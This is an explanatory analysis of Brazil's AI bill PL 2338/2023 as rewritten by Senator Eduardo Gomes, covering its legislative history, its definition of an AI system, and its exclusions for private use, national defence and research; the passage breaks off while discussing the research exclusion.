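# Eduardo Gomes's version of Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023): the definition of an AI system and the scope exclusions

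## What is Bill 2338/2023, and what was Gomes's part in it?

Bill 2338/2023 (*Projeto de Lei* 2338/2023, or PL 2338) is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It would prohibit some uses of AI, impose extra duties on others that could seriously harm people, and give certain rights to anyone an AI system affects. The Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress, passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 and had not voted on it by mid-November 2026, so none of it is in force.

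The wording that the Senate passed came from Eduardo Gomes, a Liberal Party senator for the state of Tocantins. Between April and December 2024, he replaced a text that others had drafted with a series of his own versions. He kept the basic design but introduced the list of systems and activities that the bill exempts.

### From the jurists' draft to the Senate committee

A commission of jurists appointed by the Senate spent about a year on the draft that became the bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, led the commission. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco of Minas Gerais introduced the bill in 2023. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recount this history in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. Both write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that has campaigned for the law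 and whose co-director, Bruno Bioni, contributed to the jurists' draft. Their account is useful on what changed and when, but they praise the outcome as participants in the process.

The jurists' main decision, to grade the law's duties by risk, was contentious. In 2021 and 2022, according to Zanatta and Rielli, much of the private sector wanted a law of general principles with no risk rules. Data Privacy Brasil argued at Senate hearings that such a law would be ineffective without specific rules for the most dangerous uses. Gomes kept the risk structure in every version.

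The Senate examined the bill in a temporary committee, the Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil (CTIA). The committee had the bill from August 2023, and by the end it was also considering seven other AI bills, the oldest from 2019.

### Rapporteur and substitute

In the Brazilian Congress, a committee assigns each bill to one of its members, the rapporteur (*relator*), who studies it, recommends for or against it and gives an opinion on every amendment. A rapporteur who wants extensive changes can propose a substitute (*substitutivo*), a complete replacement text. If the committee and then the full chamber adopt the substitute, it replaces the original bill and any rival bills being considered with it. The rapporteur of a contested bill therefore effectively drafts it, but still needs a majority to pass the text.

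Gomes held the post twice, first in the CTIA and then in the full Senate for the final vote. He revised his text repeatedly. From July 2024 onwards, each revision was a *complementação de voto*, a supplement to his earlier opinion with a new consolidated substitute attached. There are therefore several "Gomes texts", and a comment on one may not apply to the next. The amendment counts below come from the official record of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

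| Date | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Preliminary text | Gomes put a first draft of a substitute before the CTIA |
| 7 June 2024 | First report | Gomes presented a formal report with a substitute |
| 18 June 2024 | New report | Gomes revised the report and the substitute |
| 4 July 2024 | Supplement | Gomes accepted 21 amendments in full and 20 in part |
| 28 November 2024 | Supplement | 26 in full, 29 in part |
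| 3 December 2024 | Supplement | 26 in full, nearly 60 in part |
| 5 December 2024 | Final supplement | 27 in full, nearly 60 in part; the CTIA approved the text the same day |
| 10 December 2024 | Senate vote | The full Senate adopted the substitute |
| 17 March 2025 | Dispatch | The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies |

The CTIA had the bill on its agenda for 9 July but postponed the debate and vote at Senator Marcos Rogério's request. In September it held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. The five speakers included the vice-president of a Washington council of technology companies and a lawyer for the National Confederation of Industry (CNI).

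Two changes in these months altered the character of the bill. According to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes gave up on a single central authority for AI around the June and July versions. He replaced it with a regulatory system (known by its Portuguese initials, SIA) built on existing agencies, such as those for telecommunications, health products and civil aviation, and the Central Bank. Businesses had pressed for this because they were wary of a powerful new agency. The version of 28 November then eased the duties on high-risk uses. At the CNI's request, Gomes also removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' part in drafting impact reports. Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected that the bill was being diluted.

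The number of amendments that Gomes accepted in part doubled between 28 November and 3 December. Between 3 and 5 December, he added one amendment to the accepted list, number 157, from Senator Marcos Rogério. He rejected Rogério's attempts to remove the copyright provisions and the remaining labour provisions. Zanatta and Rielli report that the CTIA approved the result unanimously.

Senado Federal records only one change to the committee's text on the Senate floor, an adjustment of wording in article 44. An analysis of the 5 December substitute, such as Zanatta and Rielli's, therefore applies in substance to the Approved text. Senators filed another 45 amendments on the floor. Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of them, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The leaderships of three parties, including Gomes's own, had asked for separate votes on single amendments, but all these requests were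 withdrawn. Four senators voted against the substitute: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

### How definition, exclusions and risk tiers fit together

Three parts of the text, which have to be read in order, determine whether the law would apply to a given system and how heavily it would regulate that system.

The bill's definition of an "AI system" roughly covers machine-based systems that turn data into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The bill does not apply to software outside this definition, whatever harm it may do.

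The scope exclusions then exempt some systems and activities. The three most debated exclusions cover private use with no economic purpose, national defence, and research and testing before a system reaches the market. A fourth, more technical exclusion covers services that only store or transport data for AI systems, so a company that only rents disk space to an AI developer would have no duties under this law. If a cloud company also offers its own AI model, this exclusion would not cover the model, because offering it goes beyond storage.

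Most of these exclusions depend on what someone is doing, not on the technology. The same face-recognition model can be excluded when a person uses it at home to sort family photographs or an army uses it for national defence, but covered when a shop runs it on customers.

The bill sets duties for the remaining systems according to their risk tier. Nobody may develop or deploy AI for uses in the top tier, excessive risk. These uses include scoring by public authorities of citizens' social behaviour to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets services, and estimating how likely a person is to commit a crime from their traits or past behaviour. The tier also includes live biometric identification at a distance in public places, though the exceptions for police work are longer than the ban itself.

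The next level down covers high-risk uses, of which Zanatta and Rielli list twelve. They include hiring and dismissal, school and university admissions, access to essential services and welfare, medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles on public roads, support for judges, and border control. Several of these uses count as high-risk only under certain conditions. An admissions system must be a determining factor in the selection, and a medical system must pose significant risks to health. A system can therefore fall under the law and be used in a listed field without being subject to the high-risk duties. Regulators can also identify new high-risk uses.

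A program that ranks job applicants, for example, meets the definition because it produces recommendations from data. The research exclusion can apply while the developer is still working on the program in-house, but not once the developer sells it to employers. Because recruitment is on the high-risk list, the developer or the employer, depending on their roles, then has to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, an analysis of the system's effects on fundamental rights and of the measures to limit them. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review, although trade secrets can limit the explanation.

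Before releasing or using a system, the company itself can make the first judgement about its risk tier through a simplified self-assessment, called a preliminary assessment. Zanatta and Rielli summarise this as something companies "may" do, and companies can use the results afterwards to show that they comply.

The bill imposes no duties on excluded systems and requires no preliminary assessment of them. Low-risk systems are still covered, because certain rights apply at every level of risk. Even with a low-risk chatbot, people are entitled to know that they are dealing with an automated system, to have their personal data protected, and not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination.

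Excluding a system from this law does not exempt it from others, chiefly the consumer protection code and the general data protection law (LGPD). The exclusion for research and testing explicitly applies only if the developer follows consumer, environmental and data protection rules. A company that trains an unreleased model on customers' medical files, for example, would still be subject to the LGPD. But the LGPD offers less protection in two areas, because it also excludes purely private, non-economic processing by individuals and processing solely for national defence.

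### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber under article 65 of the Constitution, which requires the second house to review a bill passed by the first. If the Chamber passes the text unchanged, it goes to the president for signature, but if the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate. A rewrite in the Chamber could therefore lead to a new dispute between the houses, and that possibility has affected the timetable.

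The Chamber's rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas deputy from Paraíba. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still named him in that role in late August. In June the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote, saying that the Chamber was still working on its text and needed to talk with the Senate before moving forward (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

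By 1 October, 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill in the Chamber, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Since the elections, signals about the bill's prospects have been mixed. At the start of November, JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) predicted that AI regulation would return to the government's agenda in President Lula's next term, when the balance of power in Congress will have changed. On 19 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) described the bill as a government priority for the end of this year, still awaiting a vote in the Chamber. On this evidence, the Senate's version is the only one that either house has passed as of the start of December 2026. The Chamber also approved a separate bill on competition in digital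 markets at the beginning of December, as Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* reported on 3 December.

### Which text a reader may have in hand

Many English summaries and translations of "Brazil's AI bill" still reproduce the 2023 bill. This is an understandable mistake because the bill kept the number 2338/2023 when its text changed completely, and the 2023 wording was the only one to translate for almost a year. The mistake is serious for questions of scope, because the 2023 bill defines an AI system differently and its opening article has no list of exclusions. A reader who relies on it will conclude that the law covers activities that Gomes's text excludes.

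The versions can be quickly told apart by the names they give the regulated parties. The 2023 bill divides them into suppliers and operators, while the Approved text divides them into developers, distributors and *aplicadores*, which translators render as "applicators" or "deployers". A reference to the SIA is another sign of Gomes's version. Only the date distinguishes his December text from his earlier ones.

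## What counted as an AI system, and how closely did the text follow the OECD?

Gomes took almost all of his definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries. The OECD adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes Brazil, welcomed principles drawn from it. Legislators in several countries have since used the OECD's definition of an "AI system" as their starting point. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words in a different order.

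The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, about six months after Senator Pacheco introduced the 2023 bill. The jurists therefore wrote their draft before the change and Gomes wrote his after it, which probably explains much of the difference between the two Brazilian texts.

### The three definitions compared

The table breaks down the definitions of an AI system in the 2023 bill (as published by Senado Federal), the current text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Article 4, item I, of Gomes's substitute. The translations from Portuguese are literal.

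| Element | 2023 bill | OECD definition | Gomes's Article 4, item I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Computational system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Autonomy | Different degrees | Systems vary in their levels | Different degrees |
| Objectives | A given set of objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Inference | Designed to infer how to achieve the objectives | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate results |
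| Techniques | Machine learning and/or logic and knowledge representation | None named | None named |
| Inputs | Input data from machines or humans | The input it receives | A set of data or information it receives |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | "Such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | "In particular" a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision |
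| Environment affected | Virtual or real | Physical or virtual | Virtual, physical or real |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in their levels | Not mentioned |

The 2023 bill clearly draws on the OECD's 2019 wording, which had "a given set of human-defined objectives", the same three outputs, and "real or virtual environments". The law firm Covington & Burling wrote in its summary of the jurists' draft, *Brazil’s Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* (2023), that the definition appeared to align with the OECD's "at least in part".

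The jurists also added a list of techniques, which the OECD did not have. Under the 2023 bill, an AI system had to infer how to reach its objectives using either machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, or logic and knowledge representation, in which people encode facts and rules and the program reasons from them. Gomes deleted the list, so a system can now infer by any technique. A program that generates thousands of random bus timetables, keeps the best and varies them again does not obviously use either listed technique, so its developer could have argued that the 2023 bill did not apply. Under Gomes's text, the developer would have to argue that the program does not infer at all, which is harder.

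Adding "content" brought generative AI clearly within the definition. The 2023 bill had a closed list of outputs, so a regulator would have had to argue that a generated picture was a kind of prediction. The OECD says it made the same change to clarify that its recommendation applies to systems that produce content. Gomes also made the list open-ended by using "in particular", which works like the OECD's "such as".

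His reference to "explicit or implicit" objectives also comes directly from the OECD. A route planner has an explicit objective, to find the shortest trip, while a language model's objectives may be only implicit in the examples its developers trained it on.

Gomes left out adaptiveness, but this does not change which systems the bill covers. The OECD added the term because some systems continue to evolve after release, such as a music recommender that keeps learning from its listeners. But it wrote only that systems "vary" in their adaptiveness, so a system that never changes after release still meets its definition. A system that keeps learning also meets every element of Gomes's definition.

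The word "real" in "virtual, physical or real" looks like a drafting leftover. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" in 2023, for clarity and to match other international texts. The 2023 bill had "virtual" and "real", and Gomes added "physical" without removing "real". He probably did not intend a third category, since an environment that is real but neither physical nor virtual is hard to imagine.

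The wording did not change during the 2024 negotiations. Gomes's June report, *Parecer* (2024), already contained this definition, and his early December supplement, *Complementação de Voto*, repeated it word for word. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) translates the definition that the Senate passed, and the English version has the same elements in the same order.

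Some of the neighbouring definitions did change. The June text defined generative AI as a "system" designed to generate text, images, audio, video or code. By December, the definition used the word "model" instead, which Article 4 does not explain in any of its thirty definitions.

### What "infers" does

The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software. Without it, the definition would cover any program that turns data into a decision. Gomes's text does not define "infers", but it requires the system to infer *how to generate* a result. On the most natural reading, the test is whether the system worked out its own method or a person supplied it.

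Suppose a lender scores loan applicants in a spreadsheet. An analyst decided that applicants start with 300 points, gain one point for every R$50 of monthly income and lose 60 for each payment missed in the past year. The lender requires 320 points. An applicant who earns R$4,000 a month and has missed one payment scores 300 + 80 − 60 = 320 and gets the loan. With two missed payments, the score is 260 and the lender refuses. The result affects the applicant's life, but the spreadsheet falls outside the definition because it only applies the analyst's formula and doesn't infer how to calculate the score.

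Now suppose the lender gives a learning program the records of 100,000 past loans, including whether each borrower repaid. The program adjusts its numbers until its predictions fit the outcomes as closely as possible, and the penalty for a missed payment might end up at 37 points instead of 60. The finished model may be as simple as the analyst's formula, but it is an AI system under all three definitions because the program derived the numbers from data.

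The case is harder if the analyst copies the learned numbers into the spreadsheet. The loan officer's file is then an ordinary formula, but a learning program produced its contents. Gomes's definition of a system's life cycle includes training, which supports treating the spreadsheet as part of an AI system. A lender could reply that the spreadsheet itself infers nothing, and the text does not settle the question.

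Programs that draw conclusions from hundreds of hand-written rules, such as some that check eligibility for benefits, raise a similar doubt. The 2023 bill named logic-based techniques, so it was plainly meant to include at least some of these programs. The EU AI Act does something similar in a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes its articles. As quoted by Bezerra and colleagues, the recital lists both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. Gomes's Article 4 has no equivalent, so Brazilian regulators and courts would have to decide the question.

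Whether a system counted as AI could matter a good deal to a loan applicant. In June, Gomes accepted the part of an amendment by Senator Carlos Viana that dealt with biometric systems, but refused the part that would have taken credit assessment off the high-risk list because, he reasoned, it undeniably has significant consequences for the people concerned. Under that version of the text, an applicant refused a loan because of the trained model's score could have demanded an explanation and asked for human review. An applicant with the same income and payment record who was refused under the analyst's formula would have had neither right under this law, though consumer and data protection law would still apply.

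### Spelling checkers, spam filters and game opponents

Gomes knew that his definition would cover a lot of harmless software. In the June report, he lists uses of AI that he calls extremely simple or trivial and that society absorbed years ago: programs that turn scanned pages into editable text, spelling and grammar correction, antivirus software, filters for unwanted messages and calls, and the computer-controlled opponents in most video games. In his view, they pose no significant risk and need no specific regulation.

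He did not exclude them from the definition, however. A spam filter that learns from messages users have marked as junk meets every element because it is machine-based, infers from data how to sort new messages, and makes decisions that affect an inbox. Older products of the same kind may not. A game opponent that follows a fixed script (attack when the player comes within ten metres) is in the same position as the analyst's spreadsheet, even though the June report calls such opponents AI.

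Under the bill's risk tiers, a spelling checker is not on the high-risk list, so it needs no algorithmic impact assessment, but its maker still has to respect the rights that cover every AI system. Article 5 requires companies to disclose the use of AI through standard, easily recognisable icons or symbols. Read literally, this requirement would apply to a word processor with a trained grammar checker. If a checker marked every Indigenous surname as an error, someone might also invoke the right to have unlawful or abusive bias corrected.

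Gomes addressed antivirus software, one of the trivial uses on his list, through an exception to the duty to inform rather than by changing the definition. The exception covers systems that serve only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. He kept it from June to December, adding that regulations would set its terms.

Falling within the definition also came to involve much less work during the negotiations. The June text required developers and deployers to carry out a preliminary assessment of every AI system before its release or use, and to keep the records for five years, whatever the level of risk. Sector regulators could simplify or waive the requirement, but until they did, it applied to spelling checkers and medical software alike. On 28 November, Gomes made the assessment a voluntary good practice, which made a broad definition much easier to defend because it no longer brought automatic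 paperwork.

### Is the definition too broad?

The best-known complaint from business was about the 2023 bill, before Gomes's first draft. In January 2024, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) warned that the bill's definition "risks applying to virtually all kinds of software". It objected mainly to the words "logic and knowledge representation", since in a loose sense every program runs on logic. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies, many of which would have to comply with an AI law.

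CIPL asked for a definition identical to the OECD's or compatible with it, so that companies would not face a different test in each country. It also wanted the text to make clear that the law covers only outputs based on rules that come from the AI system itself. It gave a sophisticated Excel sheet whose logic people fully develop and control as an example of what the law should not cover.

Gomes's text meets the first request almost in full. He removed the phrase that CIPL objected to and adopted the OECD's terms, including the word "content", which CIPL had left out when it quoted the OECD definition. He did not add the clarification about human-written rules. It is unclear whether CIPL influenced him. In his June report, he thanks about thirty organisations by name, including several technology and banking associations, but not CIPL.

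For Bezerra and colleagues, a group of researchers at the University of Stirling and the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, OECD wording is itself the problem. They propose a method, VADER, for judging whether a legal definition of AI is fit for regulation. It has six requirements. The definition should:

1. be neutral between technologies;
2. use unambiguous technical terms;
3. avoid subjective ideas such as cognition;
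4. exclude work from fields outside computing;
5. exclude computing that is not AI;
6. include all AI techniques.

The researchers check a definition's scope by comparing it with examples, some AI and some not. A definition poses a "critical risk" if it fails requirement 1, 4 or 5, and needs revision if it fails only other requirements.

None of the six definitions the researchers examined passed. They rated the EU AI Act's highest, as "revision needed". They rated the OECD's 2019 and 2023 definitions, and those in a US bill on algorithmic accountability, a British AI bill and Brazil's PL 2338, as critical risks. The paper cites the Brazilian text as "Pacheco, 2023", which suggests the original bill, but the wording it quotes and scores is Gomes's, as passed by the Senate. The researchers fault both that wording and the OECD's for including things that are not AI. They also call the Brazilian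 bill ambiguous because it uses "AI agents" to mean developers, distributors and deployers, while computer scientists use the term for software.

Bezerra and colleagues say the OECD's wording would wrongly include thermostats, the mechanical governors that regulate steam engines' speed, business planning software and information dashboards. These examples are weaker evidence than the label "critical risk" suggests. The 2019 definition covered systems that "make" decisions, which a thermostat arguably does. The 2023 definition requires a system to infer how to generate them, and Bezerra and colleagues treat the two expressions as equivalent. But an ordinary thermostat follows a rule that its manufacturer built in. If "infers" has the meaning that CIPL wanted, the 2023 definition excludes the thermostat, the governor and any dashboard that only displays figures. The examples do show what the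 definition could cover if a regulator read "infers" loosely, and nothing in Gomes's text rules out that reading.

The two critics also disagree about how to fix the definition. Bezerra and colleagues recommend a list of techniques that only AI systems use, and they credit the incomplete list in the 2023 bill with helping to prevent overregulation. CIPL thought the same list made the bill too broad. It would also be hard to write a list that meets Bezerra and colleagues' own requirements, because it would have to be complete, contain nothing that other fields use, and avoid technologies that may become obsolete. Their paper marked the EU's definition down because its recital names only two families of techniques.

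Gomes answered this kind of criticism by arguing that the definition should not matter so much. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the committee's meeting on 28 November, he says that the bill follows the principle of regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, which leaves room to keep up with rapid change. On this view, counting a trained thermostat as AI does little harm, because thermostats are not used for decisions such as hiring.

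Gomes applied the principle a few days later, when he rejected three amendments that would have changed a company's role under the law only if it substantially altered a system, and not if it merely gave the system a new purpose. He rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. If a company takes a program built to sort customer complaints and uses it to rank job applications, the new use is much more serious even though the technology is the same.

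The principle is a good reply to the fear that spelling checkers will be heavily regulated, but it works less well for the loan applicants. Both lenders use their scores the same way, with the same effect on the people they turn down, yet only the lender with the trained model has an AI system. Whether the law applies therefore still depends on the technology, and the risk tiers cannot correct this because they cover only AI systems.

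A sentence explaining what "infers" covers would remove most of the doubt, and the Chamber of Deputies could still add one.

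## Why were private use and national defence left out, and what stayed covered?

Article 1(a) excludes a system "used by a natural person" (a human being, not a company) "for an exclusively private and non-economic purpose". Article 1(b) excludes a system "developed and used solely and exclusively for purposes of national defence". Gomes presented this wording on 3 December 2024, and the Senado Federal records no later change to either clause. The Câmara dos Deputados also lists both exclusions in its summary of the approved bill.

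Lawmakers commonly exempt private use because they cannot expect households to write compliance reports, and defence because armed forces keep their systems secret. In his supplement of 28 November, Gomes listed the wider exclusions among his measures to promote innovation and economic development. That reason suits research but is odd for private use, which by definition has no economic purpose. He gave no reason for the defence clause in the supplement or on 3 December. Both clauses resemble exclusions in the LGPD, and the private-use clause matches almost word for word, so he may have followed a model that Brazilian lawyers already knew.

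### From an exempt person to an exempt system

The 2023 bill defined an "operator" as a party that uses an AI system, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Private users therefore had no operator's duties, but the bill had no exclusion for private use, so it still applied to the system and to the company that supplied it.

In June 2024, Gomes replaced this with an exclusion for the system itself, but he kept the rules on generative AI and general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) in force even for private use. On 28 November, after partly accepting amendments by Senators Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, he announced that the law would not apply to any non-economic use by a natural person, including use of general-purpose and generative systems. The December text has no exception to the private-use exclusion.

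"Non-economic" also covers different uses from "non-professional". Someone selling an old bicycle online who uses AI to retouch its photo is not acting professionally but has an economic purpose, so Gomes's exclusion does not apply. A volunteer who uses AI to make unpaid videos for a mayoral candidate has no economic purpose, but that use is unlikely to count as "exclusively private". The text does not define "non-economic" or "exclusively private".

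### A fake picture of a neighbour

Suppose a man uses a commercial image app to make a realistic picture of his neighbour stealing a parcel, out of spite, and shows it only to his brother. The law does not apply to him, because his purpose is private and he earns nothing. If he sends the picture to a residents' group with 200 members, his purpose is still non-economic but less clearly "exclusively private", and a court could decide either way. If he and the neighbour run competing bakeries and he wants to drive away her customers, his purpose is economic and the law applies.

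Even then, he would have few duties under the bill. He would be a deployer (*aplicador*), which means anyone who uses an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit. But he would have none of the high-risk duties, because making pictures is not on the high-risk list. The neighbour would have to rely mainly on civil and criminal law.

The Senate dealt with criminal penalties separately. In his June report, Gomes summarised a bill by Senator Chico Rodrigues that would make the penalties for crimes against honour five times as high if the offender used AI to create or alter an image. Later that month, the Senate separated the bill from the general AI law at Rodrigues's request. Gomes also rejected an amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso that would have raised penalties for the same kind of crime.

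The company behind the app, by contrast, is a developer because it built the app to put on the market under its own name, whether the app is paid or free. Article 19 requires systems that generate synthetic content to include an identifier in it, so that others can check its authenticity or origin. The picture of the neighbour should therefore carry an identifier, as far as the technology allows and under rules that regulators would still have to write. Article 19 does not forbid the man from removing the identifier.

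To escape this duty, the company could point out that Article 1 excludes the *system* used for private purposes, not just the person using it. If nearly all its customers are private individuals, it could argue that the app itself is outside the law. This reading would have absurd results, such as denying someone who talks to a chatbot at home the right to know that it is automated. Gomes also described the exclusion as covering types of "use" by a natural person, which suggests he did not mean to exempt products.

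The June exception had made this argument much harder, since it expressly kept the rules on generative AI in force. Those rules mainly bind developers, so removing the exception relieved private users of very few obligations and gave companies a new argument. The EU AI Act avoids the problem by exempting only natural persons, and only from a deployer's obligations, when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity.

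The question is more serious if the neighbour is a child and the picture is sexual. Article 13, which lists the banned uses, covers systems for producing child sexual abuse material. On 28 November, Gomes said this ban applied whatever the company intended. But in the text of 3 December, the ban comes under the words "with the purpose of", so it would not cover an ordinary image app merely because someone could misuse it. The app's developer would still have to take measures against such misuse, as Article 13 requires for every banned use. The man's own conduct, if purely private, would be a matter for criminal law.

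If the man downloads a free model and runs it on his own computer, whoever released it is still a developer, although regulators could simplify the rules for open formats that are not high-risk. If he trains a model himself for his own amusement, the law applies to nobody. His use is private, and he is not a developer because he does not intend to market the model or offer it as a service.

### When a defence system goes to the police

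The wording of the defence clause did not change between June and December. The clause excludes a system only if it is both developed and used solely for national defence.

If the army develops software that recognises people in camera footage and uses it to watch the border, the law does not apply. But if the army then lends the software to a state police force, which uses it on the crowd outside a football stadium, the exclusion no longer applies because the software now has a use other than defence.

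The police would then face some of the strictest rules in the bill. Article 13's ban on live biometric identification has four groups of exceptions, so the police could use the software only to:

- gather evidence for a criminal case, if a judge has authorised it in advance, there are reasonable signs that the suspect was involved, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
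- look for victims or missing people, or respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, if they inform a judge immediately;
- recapture escaped defendants, or carry out arrest warrants and other restrictions that a court has ordered.

The use must also be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible official must review the software's matches. The police would need an algorithmic impact assessment before starting. If they could not remove or substantially reduce the risks it identified, they would have to stop using the software. They would also count as its developer because they had given it a new purpose. The army might have duties too, since anyone who makes a system available to others, even free of charge, is a distributor and must check that it meets the law's governance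 rules.

It is less clear whether the law would apply to the army's own use on the border. Read literally, the clause would no longer exempt that use, because the software is no longer "used solely" for defence. Judging each use separately would make more sense and would fit Gomes's principle of regulating uses and not technology, but the clause does not provide for it.

The requirement about development matters most when the army buys a product off the shelf. If a company sells the same recognition software to shops and to the army, the software was not developed solely for defence, so the law applies even when the army uses it. The duties depend on the use. A commercial language model that translates manuals for the army would carry few duties, while one that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk.

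### Comparison with the EU AI Act and the LGPD

| Area | Approved text | EU AI Act | LGPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use | Excludes systems that a natural person uses for exclusively private, non-economic purposes | Exempts natural persons from deployers' duties in purely personal, non-professional activity | Excludes data processing by a natural person for exclusively private, non-economic purposes |
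| Defence | Excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence | Excludes systems in so far as their use is exclusively military or for defence | Excludes processing solely for national defence |
| National security | No exclusion | Same exclusion as defence | Excludes processing solely for "State security" |
| Public security and criminal investigation | No exclusion | No exclusion | Excludes both and leaves them to a separate law |

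Brazil's defence exclusion is narrower than the EU's. The EU exempts a commercial product, modified or not, when it is used exclusively for military purposes, while Gomes's text does not. Because the EU exemption applies only "in so far as" a system is used that way, it covers the military use of the army's border cameras but not the police use.

Because the bill has no national security exclusion, Brazil's civilian intelligence agency could have to show that its work counts as national defence. The armed forces could face the same difficulty when they help maintain law and order within the country, as Brazil's Constitution allows. Scanning faces on a city street during such an operation would resemble policing more than national defence.

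The AI bill would partly fill a gap in how the LGPD covers policing. The LGPD excludes data processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation, but Article 13 of the AI bill would apply the LGPD's principles, where relevant, to live biometric identification by the police.

The exception for cybersecurity and cyber defence is much narrower than the defence clause, because it lifts only the duty to inform. A bank could use an intrusion detector to block a customer's login without telling the customer that AI made the decision, but the customer would keep the rights to data protection and to protection from unlawful discrimination. A system that the army developed solely for national defence and used solely for cyber defence would not need this exception, because the law would not apply to it at all.

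### The ban on autonomous weapons

Article 13 bans the development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous weapons systems. Gomes defines these as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ban does not apply when armed forces, the most obvious users of such weapons, develop and use them solely for national defence, because Article 1 excludes those systems from the entire law.

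The wording suggests that the exclusion prevails over the weapons ban, though a lawyer could argue that the ban should override it as the more specific rule. When Gomes wanted part of the law to apply despite an exclusion, he wrote that in, as he did for testing in real conditions, but he wrote nothing similar for weapons. A court also would not need to override the exclusion to give the ban some meaning, because the ban would still cover several cases.

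The ban would most clearly cover weapons used outside the armed forces, such as an armed drone that chooses its own targets and is used over a prison yard or by a private security firm. It would also cover a weapon that a manufacturer designs for both the army and the police. It might cover a weapon that a Brazilian company builds for a foreign army, since "national defence" most naturally means Brazil's own, but the text is unclear on this.

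The ban could also affect companies that do not make weapons. A developer of image-recognition software for farm drones would have to take measures to stop customers from using it in autonomous weapons. Whether it would have to refuse the Brazilian army depends on whether use in a weapon the law does not cover can still count as a banned use.

The private-use exclusion leaves a stranger gap. A man who builds a gun that fires automatically at intruders, purely to protect his home, has a private and non-economic purpose. On a literal reading, the ban does not apply to him, though it would apply to a farmer who used the same gun to guard cattle he raises for sale. Criminal and firearms law would still apply to both.

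The ban would therefore restrict police forces and private companies much more than the military. That may be reasonable, but Article 13 looks like a general prohibition when read alone.

### Who wanted different wording?

The defence clause drew little public dispute. Senator Marcos Rogério's amendment to the exclusions dealt with private use and research, not defence. None of the amendments Gomes discussed on 28 November or 3 December would have changed the clause. An adviser from the Military Public Prosecutor's Office and an intelligence official from the Ministry of Justice spoke at a committee hearing in October 2023, but that hearing was about cybercrime and criminal justice and took place months before Gomes's first draft.

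Senators argued more about the police. In July 2024, Mecias de Jesus proposed that the governance rules for public bodies should not apply where they would endanger public security or hamper investigations. This would have moved the bill closer to the LGPD. The same amendment would have made the use of AI an aggravating factor in criminal sentencing. Gomes rejected the amendment, saying that the bill dealt only with the civil-law side of AI, not criminal matters. That was a reason to reject the sentencing proposal but not the governance one, since his own text already regulated police use of AI in detail.

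Gomes gave a stronger answer to another of Jesus's amendments, which would have deleted the ban on live biometric identification. He said these systems produce false matches and miss real ones, especially with already marginalised groups. Jesus also wanted to take AI used in the justice system off the high-risk list when a person supervises it. Gomes refused because the people in charge may trust the results too much.

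The digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil backed the text of 28 November, in which Gomes had already widened the private-use exclusion. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), published on 3 December, the setbacks it regretted concerned workers' rights and protection against automation, not the private-use exclusion.

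## How much research and testing could be done outside the law?

Article 1(c) excludes research, testing and development done before an AI system reaches the market or enters service. Gomes rewrote this clause more often than the ones on private use and defence, and it went through at least four wordings between April and December 2024. The changes affected whether the exclusion would cover only scientists or also companies building products, and whether a developer could test an unfinished system on the public without following the law.

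### Four versions of the clause

The April draft excluded "testing, development and research" that did not reach the market. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, objected in *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), a technical note written for Gomes's office. The institute argued that the draft drew an arbitrary line between research that stays off the market and research that eventually reaches it. It proposed excluding research even after release, as long as the purpose remained exclusively scientific.

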